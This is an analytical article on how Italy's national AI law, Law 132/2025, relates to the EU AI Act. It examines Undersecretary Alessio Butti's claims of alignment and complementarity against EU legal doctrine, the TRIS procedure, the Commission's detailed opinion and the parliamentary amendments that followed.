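# Alessio Butti on how Italy's AI law relates to the EU AI Act

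## Background: Butti, the Italian law and the limits set by EU law

Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 10 October 2025, alongside the EU's Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. Italy was the first member state to adopt a comprehensive national AI framework, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025). The text, in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), has 28 articles, compared with the AI Act's 113. It sets general principles, adds rules for health care, work, the professions and the courts, names the national AI authorities, amends copyright and criminal law, and empowers the government to issue further decrees. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary who steered it through Parliament, describes it as complementary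 to the AI Act and fully aligned with it. Whether that can be true depends partly on how far EU law lets a member state legislate on a subject that a regulation already covers.

### Butti and his office

Butti belongs to Brothers of Italy, the party of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, and became an undersecretary in her office on 31 October 2022. Meloni set out his duties in a decree that the official journal, Gazzetta Ufficiale (2022), published that December. She gave him her powers over technological innovation and the digitalisation of the state, including the power to promote legislation. The decree lists artificial intelligence among the emerging technologies he is responsible for. She also gave him her functions over AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy. His only duty on cybersecurity is to cooperate with the competent authorities.

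Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, formally presented the bill, but Butti's involvement began with its preparation. In November 2023 he attended the launch of a committee of experts on a national AI strategy (AgID, 2023). He later told Astorri, in the Il Giornale interview *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, that much of the committee's work had gone into the bill. He also has an institutional stake in the law, because Article 19 entrusts the national AI strategy to his department, the part of the prime minister's office that deals with innovation, and Article 20 gives the department's head a seat on the committee that coordinates the two AI authorities. Radiocor's *Governo* reported that he was present in June 2026 when a new committee of 13 started work on updating the strategy. He still held the post on 26 November 2026, when La Provincia Pavese's *Butti*,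 an agency report, covered one of his speeches.

### How the bill became law

The Italian government started work on the bill before the AI Act was final. Butti says this work began even before the trilogue, the negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which opened in June 2023. His committee was launched five months later, so his date is right only if he is counting earlier preparations. The cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Drafted Bill on Provisions and delegation to the Government on artificial intelligence*. The EU dates in the table below come from a dossier by the Italian parliament's research services, Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

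| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | The European Parliament approves the AI Act |
| 23 April 2024 | The Italian cabinet approves the bill |
| 20 May 2024 | Meloni and Nordio present the bill in the Senate |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council of the EU approves the AI Act |
| 2 August 2024 | Italy notifies the bill to the European Commission |
| 4 November 2024 | The Commission issues a detailed opinion |
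| 20 March 2025 | The Senate passes an amended bill |
| 25 June 2025 | The Chamber of Deputies passes it with further changes, by 136 to 94 with 5 abstentions |
| 17 September 2025 | The Senate gives final approval, by 77 to 55 with 2 abstentions |
| 10 October 2025 | Law 132/2025 enters into force |

The bill thus reached the Senate one day before the Council's vote. Giulia Agrati, a researcher at the University of Milan, stresses this timing. A national law that accompanies an EU regulation should only apply it, and Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, finds it hard to see how a bill could apply a text that the EU had not yet adopted. She concedes that the EU had adopted the AI Act by the time Parliament voted. The early start therefore counts mainly against the first draft. Parliament had the finished AI Act for more than a year before the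 last vote, so any mismatch that remained needs another explanation.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act's requirements depend on a system's risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps a judge interpret the law, may go on sale only if their makers manage the risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and generated content. The Act imposes hardly any duties on most other AI systems. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

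Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. A provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must make synthetic sound, images, video and text detectable as artificial. A deployer, an organisation that uses a system in its work, must disclose deepfakes and, in some cases, generated text on matters of public interest. It must also tell people when it exposes them to emotion recognition. The article requires these results but leaves their form largely open. For instance, it does not require a particular acronym or a disclosure at a set moment in a broadcast.

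Systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act altogether, and there member states keep their own powers.

Even within its scope, the Act needs national legislation to work. Each state must designate a market surveillance authority, which supervises systems on sale and in use, and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Each must also set penalties within the ceilings of Article 99, which for banned practices reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 20 of the Italian law makes ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency, the market surveillance authority and the contact point for the EU institutions. It makes AgID the notifying authority, while the Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance regulators keep supervision in their own fields. Parliament left the penalties to the government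 through a legislative delegation, a clause that lets the government issue decrees with the force of law within set limits. Article 24 gave the government twelve months to issue them.

### Why a national law beside a regulation is delicate

EU legislation consists mainly of directives and regulations. A directive sets an aim, and each member state writes its own law to reach it. A regulation binds people and authorities across the Union without a national act, which lawyers call direct applicability. The AI Act is a regulation, so a national parliament legislating on AI after 2024 is adding to law that already binds its citizens.

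The European Court of Justice decided the leading case on the subject, *Variola* (case 34/73), on 10 October 1973. An importer had contested charges on goods unloaded in Italian ports, and a court in Trieste asked, among other things, whether a state may reproduce a regulation's provisions in a national measure. The Court held that states must not obstruct the direct applicability of regulations or use any procedure that conceals a rule's European nature from the people it binds. The concern is that someone who finds a duty in an Italian statute will take it for Italian law, which Italian judges interpret and the Italian Parliament can amend. Its meaning may then diverge from that of the same words in France or Poland, without anyone putting the question to the Court of Justice.

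In a later case against Italy (272/83, decided in 1985), however, the Court accepted that regional laws could repeat some elements of a regulation where this kept those laws coherent and intelligible to their readers. National implementing measures are also lawful if they meet three conditions set out by Agrati. They must not obstruct the regulation's direct application, they must not disguise where the rules come from, and they must stay within any discretion the regulation gives the state and specify how the state will use it.

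Stricter national duties raise the problem of gold-plating, the practice of adding national obligations to those in EU law. Many directives allow this because they set only a minimum, though it is unpopular with business. Agrati thinks national measures stricter than the AI Act are inadmissible. Camilla Burelli, who teaches EU law at the same university, is more cautious. In *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, Burelli (2025) writes that gold-plating is unlawful here if the AI Act harmonises fully, meaning that it sets a maximum as well as a minimum. She thinks the choice of a regulation suggests that it does. But she also quotes another scholar, Inglese, who believes the EU legislator wanted to move away from the rigid contrast between minimum and maximum harmonisation, and she grants that the Act leaves states room in various places.

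The Act gives more support to the stricter reading than Burelli's caution suggests. Under its first recital, the regulation prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. A recital only guides interpretation, but this one is consistent with the articles. Article 2(11), for example, allows states to keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers where employers use AI. That permission would serve little purpose if states were already free to add duties.

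A national rule can therefore relate to the AI Act in three ways. It can fill a gap, as when Italy names ACN as its market surveillance authority, which the Act requires but leaves Italy to choose. It can repeat the Act, for instance by again requiring chatbot makers to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Or it can add a stricter duty, for instance by prescribing the wording and position of a label where Article 50 requires only disclosure. Only a rule that fills a gap is complementary in the ordinary sense. A rule that repeats the Act is aligned with it in content but may still be unlawful under *Variola*, so the two parts of Butti's description, complementary and aligned, need to be checked separately. A stricter duty is allowed only if a provision of the Act permits it.

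The size of these gaps is disputed. One could argue that wherever the Act has no specific rules for a sector, a state may write its own. Advocate General Szpunar reasoned similarly in 2024, in a case about Airbnb, that a regulation does not block national law outside its scope. Burelli rejects the parallel. She argues that the AI Act is horizontal, meaning that it applies to every use of AI in every sector except those it expressly excludes, so its silence about a sector does not allow states to legislate there. Applied fully, this argument would leave states very little beyond the tasks the Act assigns to them, which seems to go too far. A rule about what a lawyer owes a client is not obviously a rule about AI systems, even when the lawyer uses one. Burelli's argument is much stronger against national clauses that restrict the use of the systems themselves.

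### The TRIS procedure

The Commission normally challenges a national law after a state has adopted it, but Directive (EU) 2015/1535 lets it review some kinds of rule in draft, through the TRIS procedure. Member states must send the Commission every draft "technical regulation" and explain why they need it. The term covers requirements for products and rules aimed at information society services, meaning services that companies provide online, at a distance and at the user's request. In the Italian bill, Agrati identifies only three passages as technical regulations, one on public procurement and two on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission's silence about the rest of the bill therefore did not mean that it had approved it. Burelli gives the example of the bill's definition of an AI model, which she thought clashed with the AI Act but which the Commission left alone because it was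 not formally a technical regulation.

Once the Commission has received the draft, the state must wait three months before adopting it. During that time the Commission and the other member states can send comments or issue a detailed opinion. The state must take comments into account as far as possible, but they do not lengthen the wait. A detailed opinion is a formal finding that the draft may create obstacles to free movement in the internal market. If one is issued, the state must report what it intends to do about the objection, and the Commission comments on the reply.

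A detailed opinion also extends the wait from three months to six for rules on products and to four for rules on information society services, counted from the day the Commission received the draft. Italy's three months ended on Saturday 2 November 2024, and the Commission issued its opinion the following Monday. The longer wait then ran until early December 2024 if the contested clauses are rules on services, or until early February 2025 if they are rules on products. Italy complied in either case. The Senate committees did not take up the bill between 27 November 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to the record of sittings in Gazzetta Ufficiale, and final adoption came only in September.

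In *CIA Security* (1996) and *Unilever Italia* (2000), the Court of Justice held that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that a state failed to notify or adopted during the waiting period after notification. A state that then makes its draft stricter or significantly widens its scope must notify it again.

A national rule can be unlawful even if the state keeps to the timetable. A detailed opinion does not itself open an infringement case, but if the state adopts the rule anyway, the Commission can open one under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It first sends a letter of formal notice, then issues a reasoned opinion, and finally can bring the case before the Court of Justice. Agrati reports that the Commission's opinion on the Italian bill came with such a warning. EU law also obliges Italian judges and officials to set aside any national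 rule that conflicts with a regulation, without waiting for the Commission to act. Agrati doubts that this will help much in practice, because officials will usually face the problem before any judge does. Officials cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice, and she expects them to turn first to the Italian text.

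## What Butti has said about the two laws

Butti has called the Italian text coherent with the AI Act, fully aligned with it and complementary to it. He has also said that it sets rules in fields where the EU has no power to act. These claims differ in strength. Two laws are coherent as long as they do not contradict each other. A fully aligned law follows the other's terms and requirements throughout, which is easiest if it adds nothing, whereas a complementary law has to add something. Butti has not made all these claims at once, and his choice seems to depend partly on his audience.

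### From the launch to April 2025

Butti welcomed the AI Act before Italy had its own AI bill. On 9 December 2023, the day after the EU institutions reached a provisional deal on the Act, he and the business minister, Adolfo Urso, called the deal a significant step forward, as ANSA reported in *AI agreement significant step forward say Urso, Butti* (2023).

When the cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, Butti talked mainly about Italy being first. The news site The Conservative reports that, at an event linked to the insurers' association Ania, he called the day significant because no other European government had voted on an AI bill since the European Parliament's final vote on the Act. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Video e immagini alterati con l'intelligenza artificiale*, he explained at the launch which bodies would set the strategy, supervise and impose penalties, and said the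 bill was of good quality. Neither remark concerns how the two laws fit together.

The cabinet did address that question in its communiqué of the same day, which Business24 reproduced. It said that the bill "does not overlap" with the EU regulation and accompanies it in the areas that belong to national law. Bird & Bird's *Le norme italiane sull'intelligenza artificiale*, a law firm's summary of the text that the Senate passed in March 2025, has almost the same wording. No known source reports Butti himself saying that the law does not duplicate the AI Act. The phrase is therefore a paraphrase when used to describe his view, though he belongs to the government that issued the communiqué.

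There is also no known public reply from Butti to the Commission's detailed opinion of 4 November 2024. He could have replied at the Senate committee sittings he attended on 20 and 27 November. At the first, Senator Basso of the Democratic Party said that his group's amendments to four articles would harmonise the bill with the AI Act, as many of the experts at the hearings had urged. Senator Nave of the Five Star Movement said that many of his group's amendments had the same purpose. The minutes of both sittings, in Senato della Repubblica (2024), contain no answer from Butti and no mention of the opinion, though the second sitting lasted fifteen minutes. Italy had to reply to the Commission under the TRIS procedure in any case, so Butti's silence does not prove that the government ignored the objections. But when he later vouched for the bill's coherence, he had not publicly answered any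 specific objection.

His next known statement dates from 18 April 2025, when Espansione TV, a station in his home area of Como, quoted him as calling the bill "absolutely coherent" with the AI Act. He added that the bill aimed to ensure that technological development respects people, not to control technology. He did not mention that the Senate had by then replaced the bill's own definitions of an AI system and an AI model with references to Article 3 of the Act, which made his claim easier to defend than it would have been at the launch.

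Espansione TV added, in its own words, that Italy was thereby transposing the AI Act. The Act is a regulation and needs no transposition, so this is a small example of the confusion that worried the Court of Justice in *Variola*.

### The exchange on AI bias

On 28 May 2025 Butti had to apply the idea of alignment to a proposed definition of "AI bias". Two committees of the Chamber of Deputies were examining an amendment by Enrico Cappelletti of the Five Star Movement that would have added the definition to the bill. The term refers to prejudices that a system picks up from its data and reproduces in its results. One deputy gave the example of software that compares job applicants' CVs.

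According to the minutes in Camera dei deputati (2025), Butti opposed the amendment, arguing that national law had to stay aligned with European law and that the AI Act does not define AI bias. Anna Ascani of the Democratic Party had suggested "hallucinations" as an Italian alternative to the English word "bias". Butti rejected that too, saying scientists had repeatedly found it practically impossible to give the phenomenon a single definition. He agreed that data quality had to be addressed earlier in the process.

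Emma Pavanelli, also of the Five Star Movement, replied that she did not see why, in that case, the government had opposed her amendment earlier in the sitting. It cited the AI Act and would have aligned the definition of an AI system with the Act's. Giulia Pastorella of the centrist party Azione also wanted alignment but pointed out that the Act does deal with bias, even though it does not define it. Its provisions on high-risk systems let providers use sensitive personal data to prevent or reduce discriminatory results. She suggested covering bias elsewhere in the bill if the government did not want it among the definitions. The committees rejected Cappelletti's amendment.

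Pavanelli's charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds, because the bill's definitions already referred to the AI Act by then. Her amendment could have changed little, and rejecting it made little difference to the bill's alignment with the Act. That was the obvious answer to her, but the minutes do not show that Butti gave it.

Pastorella's point is harder to dismiss because it shows that bias is not foreign to the Act. Butti still had a reasonable legal case for leaving bias undefined in Italian law, since an Italian definition might have led Italian judges away from the Court of Justice's reading. But the reason he gave, that the AI Act contains no such definition, would also have required removing the bill's definition of "data". The Senate had kept that definition, and Burelli, in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, describes the version in the enacted law as autonomous. Applied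 beyond definitions, the same reasoning would prevent the Italian law from adding anything to the Act.

Four associations of film and television authors welcomed Butti's answer, particularly his remark about data quality, in a statement that CinemaItaliano.info published as *AIDAC, 100A, ANAC e WGI*. The statement, which dates his speech one day too early, used his answer to argue for changing the bill's copyright article to rule out unauthorised use of protected works, although Butti had said nothing about copyright in that exchange.

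### The interviews of September and October 2025

After the Senate's final vote on 17 September 2025, Butti gave Alfieri his fullest account of how the two laws relate. The Catholic daily Avvenire published it the next morning in the article *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali*. He said the AI Act is important but covers only part of the subject, because it regulates technical procedures and risk assessment and does not go into detail on ethics. In his account, the Italian law starts from the country's own characteristics, from research to small and medium-sized firms, and provides a framework for business, public administration, health care and justice. He called it "therefore complementary to the European regulation" and said it also deals with questions outside the EU's powers, such as defence and security.

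The rest of the interview gives some idea of what he thought the law added:

- **Health data.** He wanted to give weight to data for non-profit research, which he considered essential for reconciling innovation with the protection of people.
- **Deepfakes.** The new offence of spreading harmful AI-generated fakes, which carries one to five years in prison, had been much debated, as had the copyright article. He proposed a task force working around the clock against manipulated content and said the problem needed international agreements.
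- **Security.** The government had done a great deal of work on defence and security, he said, and new technologies would increasingly affect the balance between democracies and authoritarian states.
- **Strategy.** The government would update the national strategy every two years, or more often if necessary.
- **Unfinished business.** Measures on sustainable data centres would go into a separate "defence decree".

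Alfieri also raised the criticism that the law was too generic and that the real rules would come only with the government's decrees. Butti denied this, citing €1 billion of public investment, the choice of two agencies that were already operating, and the law's ethical and social references, which he called precise and consistent with the Constitution.

His case for calling the law complementary is strongest on funding, agencies and the new crime, because the AI Act does not finance Italian start-ups or create criminal offences, and it leaves each state to choose its authorities. He is less convincing on ethics. The Act's ban on social scoring is an ethical judgement backed by heavy fines, and its requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems is more than a technical procedure. Alfieri lists the Italian law's main principles, including transparency, explainable algorithms and human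 dignity, and finds their language not very different from the EU's.

Butti gave a shorter version of the argument in another national newspaper on the same day. Speaking to Cruciani (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*, he again concluded that the law was complementary, but this time he listed criminal liability, along with defence and security, as outside the EU's competence. This goes too far, because EU directives can set minimum rules for some crimes. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, for example, obliges member states to criminalise certain sexual deepfakes. The Italian offence still adds something to the AI Act, but in a field where the EU can also legislate.

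Two days later, Butti told Roncoroni in an interview for a Como newspaper (*I vantaggi dell'"AI Act" «Meno costi, dati sicuri e imprese competitive»*) that Italy was the first EU country with a national framework "fully aligned" with the AI Act. This time he did not call the law complementary. Most of the interview was about local companies, and he promised them certainty about the rules, common standards and simpler routes to adopting AI. The audience may explain the change in description, since a manufacturer who has to comply with both laws wants to hear that the second adds no burden, while a general reader may want to know why Italy needed a second law. This is only a guess, because there are so few interviews.

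The phrase "fully aligned" appeared again on 1 October in a weekly magazine article, *Regole certe per supportare la crescita di start-up e aziende innovative*, but as the words of the journalist, Da Rold, rather than Butti. The article quotes Butti on giving businesses a clear and stable perimeter and on critics who see only red tape. The claim was also early. Cleary Gottlieb argued in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* that only the decrees would make clear how far the law was integrated with the EU framework, because the government had drafted the law before the AI Act was adopted.

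On 10 October, the day the Italian law came into force, Butti told Astorri that it dealt with security, defence and criminal liability. He also said that it provided a hierarchy of risks, and codes of conduct that the most important companies would have to follow. Those sound like features of the AI Act. The Italian law has no risk categories of its own, and in March Butti had opposed an amendment by Basso that would have added a reference to levels of risk. He may have conflated the two laws, or the newspaper may have shortened his answer.

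### The statements of 2026

In 2026 Butti again emphasised Italy's lead. The headline quotation in *Butti e l'Italia che progredisce nel segno dell'IA* (Caruso, 2026), an interview published on 26 June, is that the EU had named Italy as the first country to build a national system of AI governance. Such recognition would concern how quickly Italy set up its institutions, not whether the law's provisions are compatible with the AI Act.

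On 26 November he spoke in Rome at an event held by the news agency Adnkronos. La Provincia Pavese reported that he warned that rules risk becoming obsolete before anyone approves them, and described his approach as a legislator as "fewer rules, more vision". He did not mention the AI Act in the reported remarks, but the slogan fits a law that adds little to the Act better than one that fills large gaps in it.

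### Defence and security

Butti discussed defence and security in three of the interviews. His legal premise is largely correct. The AI Act exempts systems used only for these purposes, so Italy could have written its own rules for them.

Article 6 of Law 132/2025, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, excludes national security and defence activities from the law's scope. It requires those who carry them out to respect fundamental rights and constitutional freedoms, but they already had to do that. The EU AI Act has roughly the same exclusion, so neither law specifies which AI systems a defence ministry may use.

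Senator Aurora Floridia of the Greens and Left Alliance proposed amending Article 6 of the bill to ban the use of AI to build or enhance offensive weapons, which Butti opposed in March 2025. The article also required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy. The Chamber deleted this rule, the bill's most specific security requirement, before Butti told Avvenire that the law dealt with security. The rapporteur, Senator Rosa, reminded colleagues of the deletion just before the final vote, according to Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025).

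He may have meant cybersecurity. Article 18 of the Italian law tasks ACN, the cybersecurity agency, with promoting AI as a resource for strengthening national cybersecurity, including through partnerships with private companies. This is a real but modest addition, since it authorises projects and sets no rules for AI systems. ACN's larger role is supervision, and in the Como interview Butti said the agency steps in with inspections and corrective measures when a system is insecure or someone breaches a technical obligation. But the AI Act already requires this market surveillance, so it is a poor example of Italy legislating where the EU has no authority.

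### Alignment and addition

The law can be both fully aligned with the AI Act and complementary to it if the two descriptions apply to different parts of the law. Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models, as the Chamber's committee on legislation noted in an opinion published by the Camera dei deputati. The requirements for those systems and models would then be the aligned part, and the investment fund, the agencies and the deepfake offence would be the complementary part.

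This is probably the best version of Butti's position, but he has not put it that way in any known statement. His favourite example of an addition is defence, where the law adds least. The paragraph came from amendments by opposition senators, who reworded them at the request of the rapporteurs and the government.

In the final Senate debate, Senator Spagnolli of the Autonomies group granted that the bill faithfully followed European indications but dismissed it as a simple bureaucratic exercise. Butti could answer by listing what the law adds, but each addition that affects AI systems themselves must be reconciled with Article 3(5), the general provision that the law creates no new obligations. Including that provision does not guarantee that every other article is consistent with it.

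## The Commission's objections and the changes made to the bill

Italy notified the bill to the Commission under the number 2024/0438/IT, and the Commission replied with a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814. In July 2024, the Senate's constitutional affairs committee had already repeated the government's claim that the bill and the EU AI Act did not overlap, but advised aligning the bill's definition of AI models with the Act's. The committee's opinion is printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

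### What the Commission objected to

Burelli and Agrati both rely on an annex to the record of the Chamber's sitting of 11 November 2024, and they name only two provisions as contested: Article 5(1)(d), on data centres, and Article 23(1), on labelling AI-generated content. The Senate EU policies committee's summary of the opinion, dated 27 November 2024 and printed in the same Senato della Repubblica document, contains ten points on nine articles. *AI Legislation*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the same objections.

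The Commission therefore did comment on the definition of AI models, contrary to what Burelli thought. The two accounts may still be compatible. In the Senate summary, the Commission mostly "suggests", "invites" or "recalls", but states outright that the labelling duty overlaps with and goes beyond the AI Act. The Chamber annex may have listed only the objections to technical regulations and left out the accompanying advice. The distinction between objections and advice matters for the TRIS waiting period, but much less for Butti's claim of alignment, since the advice also concerned conflicts with the AI Act.

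The sources also disagree on the opinion's date. Burelli and Agrati give 4 November, while the Senate committee and Hogan Lovells give 5 November, as does Faini's written evidence to the Chamber, *Osservazioni e proposte* (2025). One may be the date of the document and the other the date it reached Rome. The difference would matter only if Italy had argued that the opinion came too late, and no known source reports that it did.

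On 20 November the EU policies committee found no conflict with EU law, perhaps because it had not yet seen the Commission's opinion. But on 27 November it listed the Commission's objections, cited *Variola*, and cleared the pending amendments on the assumption that Parliament would respect the opinion.

The table compares the notified text with the enacted one. The objections are the Commission's, as the Senate committee summarised them, unless the table names someone else.

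| Article (old → new) | Notified wording | Objection | Final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(2) → 1(2) | Courts and officials must read the law in line with "EU law" | Name the AI Act | They must read it in line with the AI Act |
| 2 → 2 | Italy's own definitions of AI systems and models | The definition of models differs; refer to the Act instead | References to Article 3 of the Act |
| 5(1)(d) → 5(1)(d) | Public buyers are to prefer suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | Clarify "critical" and limit it to national security. Burelli and Agrati: the preference for Italy restricts free movement | They may prefer suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy |
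| 7(3) → 7(3) | Patients learn of the use of AI, its benefits and its decision logic | Limit the duty to the use of AI | Patients learn of the use of AI |
| 12 → 13 | Professionals may use AI exclusively for support tasks | Remove limits on systems that are not high-risk | Professionals use AI solely for support tasks |
| 14 → 15 | Courts may use AI only for organisation and legal research | Align with Article 6(3) of the Act | Judges keep every decision on law, facts and evidence |
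| 18 → 20 | AgID and ACN are the AI authorities | Authorities need the independence that EU law requires of data protection authorities | AgID and ACN remain, with more precise roles |
| 22(3) → 24 | The government may regulate unlawful uses of AI comprehensively | Article 99 of the Act already deals with penalties | The government may "adapt and specify" the rules on unlawful development and use |
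| 23(1)(b) → none | Broadcasters must use an "IA" label | Overlaps with Article 50 and goes beyond it | Deleted |
| 23(1)(c) → none | Video platforms must protect the public from misleading AI content | Unclear how this avoids overlapping with Article 50 | Deleted |

Commentators disagreed on how far Parliament had met the objections. Agrati thinks it generally accepted them, but judges this mainly by the two provisions in the Chamber annex. *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), published by the law firm ADVANT Nctm the day after the Senate's first vote, found that only the definitions had been corrected. That is too harsh, because the Senate had also shortened the clause on patients and removed the label. Faini told the Chamber that the Senate had only partly resolved the problems, which fits the ten points best.

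The changes to the bill fell short most clearly on the authorities. The rapporteurs' amendment 18.100 specified what AgID and ACN would each do but did not make them more independent of the government. Butti later cited the choice of these agencies as a strength of the law.

### The label on AI-generated broadcasts

Article 23 of the government's text, *ddl intelligenza artificiale* (2024), would have amended the Italian code on audiovisual media. If a television channel illustrated a report on a flood with AI-generated video that viewers would take for real footage, the author of the report or the rights holder, here the channel, would have had to mark the video visibly with the acronym "IA". The mark would have had to appear at the beginning and the end, and after each advertising break. For sound, an announcement or another suitable technology would have been enough. The requirement would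 also have covered streaming, video on demand and material that AI had altered only in part.

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the channel is a deployer and the flood video is a deepfake. The channel must clearly disclose that the video is artificial, no later than when a viewer first sees it. But it can choose the words or symbol, and it does not have to repeat them after the advertisements. With both laws in force, a notice that satisfied the AI Act in France could have failed to meet the requirements in Italy.

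The bill was laxer than the Act on one point. It exempted manifestly creative, satirical, artistic or fictional programmes from the label, whereas the Act still requires some disclosure of deepfakes in such works, in a way that does not spoil them. A satirical show that relied on the Italian exemption could have broken EU law. Senator Basso wanted to extend the label to fiction because children might imitate what they saw. The government joined the rapporteurs in opposing this on 11 March 2025, according to the committee minutes in Senato della Repubblica.

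The Commission's objection to the clause on video platforms was less conclusive, because Article 50 binds those who develop or use AI systems, and a platform that only hosts someone else's video may do neither. Burelli thinks the clause was unlawful even if it added no duty, because it pursued the same aims as Article 50. She also argues that the labelling rules went beyond Article 53(1)(c) of the Act, but that provision requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy, which is a separate matter from labelling. The Senate summary does not attribute that argument to the Commission.

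At the sitting of 11 March, the rapporteurs and the government had still not given an opinion on one amendment to Article 23. Nine days later the Senate passed the bill without the article, which Agrati considers the most significant change to the bill. Deleting the article removed the conflict but delayed the protection, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act was due to apply only from August 2026.

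### Definitions and patient information

Parliament followed the Commission most closely on these two subjects. The rapporteurs' amendment 2.100 added the references to the Act's definitions. Butti also supported amendment 2.15, from Forza Italia senators, after they reworded it to match. The Italian law still has one inaccuracy, because it defines "AI models" by Article 3(63) of the Act, which defines only general-purpose models.

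Burelli would have removed the definitions altogether, since even a reference to the Act may obscure the rule's European origin. Agrati has a similar concern about a clause that refers readers to the Act's definitions for anything the Italian law does not expressly cover. Readers might conclude that the Act applies only where there is no Italian rule. Neither objection can be attributed to the Commission, because it had asked for the references.

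Amendment 7.100, which aligned the bill with EU law, left patients with only a right to know that AI is in use, less than the government had first proposed. Burelli argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides transparency where automated processing leads to sensitive medical decisions. But the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision concerns automated decisions, so a patient whose doctor merely consults an AI tool may not be able to rely on it.

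### Professions and courts

The Commission asked Italy to remove every restriction on professionals' use of systems that are not high-risk. The rapporteurs first proposed deleting the word "exclusively". They then submitted a second version, and the final article describes the use of AI as aimed solely at support tasks. Agrati considers "aimed at" more permissive than "permitted for". The gain is small because the restriction still covers every AI system, whatever its risk.

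The article on courts changed more. The notified text listed the permitted uses of AI, which were organising and simplifying judicial work and searching case law and scholarship. The Commission pointed to Article 6(3) of the AI Act, under which a system in a listed high-risk field does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Amendment 14.100 dropped the list and reserved every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence to the judge. It also added a requirement that, until the AI Act is fully implemented, the justice ministry must authorise the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts.

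On 19 March 2025, the Senate's justice committee called for restoring the original list of permitted uses, the opposite of what the Commission had asked for. The final text does not contain the list.

In *Sugli inviti rivolti dalla Commissione europea all'Italia di modificare il d.d.l*, the legal scholar Salvatore Orlando (2025) argues that the Commission's requests on health care, the professions and the courts were unfounded. He distinguishes using an AI system, meaning the technical activity of running it, from using its output, and argues that the EU has no general power to legislate on the use of output. If he is right, how far a lawyer may rely on an AI-generated draft would be a matter for national law, which would help Butti's case.

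However, the distinction is hard to maintain. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, so the EU already regulates some uses of output. That does not refute Orlando, who denies only that the EU has a general power to do so. But the Italian articles refer to the use of AI systems, which Orlando leaves to the EU.

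### The two alignment clauses

Article 1(2) governs how courts and officials interpret the law. The government's version referred to EU law in general. The Commission suggested naming the AI Act, and four months later, on 11 March 2025, the rapporteurs, Rosa of Brothers of Italy and Minasi of the League, tabled amendment 1.100 to do so. *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, a commentary on the enacted law, approves of the change and attributes it to a parliamentary amendment, which is formally correct, although the Commission had suggested it first. The new reference is more precise but narrower, since it leaves out the GDPR and the rest of EU law. The omission has little practical effect because EU law takes precedence anyway.

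The minutes in Senato della Repubblica record no opinion from Butti on amendment 1.100. They show only that he joined the rapporteurs in resisting the other amendments to Article 1.

His position on Article 3(5) is clearer. The clause grew out of two opposition amendments, 3.1 from the Democratic Party and 3.2 from the centrist party Italia Viva. Minasi proposed new wording for both, and the government agreed. The reworded texts are identical, so the rapporteurs probably wrote the final version, although the idea may have come from the opposition. The Senate summary doesn't mention any request from the Commission for such a clause.

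Butti thus supported a general promise to add no obligations for AI systems. At the same sitting he opposed Basso's amendment 12.1, which would have deleted the article on the professions. Basso wanted to delete it because the professions themselves disagreed about it, but the deletion would also have removed the restriction the Commission had objected to.

### Data centres and servers in Italy

The data-centre clause required public authorities to steer the state's online purchasing platforms towards suppliers that kept critical data in Italy. The authorities also had to respect competition law and the principles of non-discrimination and proportionality.

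Agrati, citing Burelli, reports that the Commission criticised both the vague word "critical" and the preference for Italian sites. But Burelli presented the second criticism as her own, and the Senate summary records only the Commission's request to clarify "critical" and limit it to national security. The Commission may have thought this limit would be enough, since the EU treaties allow some restrictions on free movement for reasons of public security.

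The Senate replaced "critical" with "strategic", and "are" with "may be" before "preferred". The first change may be substantive, because Italy's rules on cloud services for public bodies classify data as ordinary, critical or strategic, and reserve "strategic" for data whose compromise could harm national security. If Article 5 uses the word in that sense, the change does what the Commission asked. The second change makes the preference optional. Agrati still finds the preference unjustified, because the law continues to suggest that public buyers treat suppliers differently according to where their data centres are.

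Amendments 5.15 to 5.17 would have removed that difference within the EU by adding, as Burelli explains, "or of a member state of the European Union" after the reference to national territory. The rapporteurs opposed them on 11 March and the government agreed, with no reason recorded in the minutes. Butti could have defended the clause by arguing that a state may want its most sensitive data on its own soil, under its own police and courts. That argument would justify an exception to free movement, but it does not show that the clause follows European rules.

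The EU policies committee had suggested rewarding suppliers that used data centres in Italy or, failing that, in NATO countries. The NATO criterion would have excluded Ireland, a major location for data centres, and included the United States.

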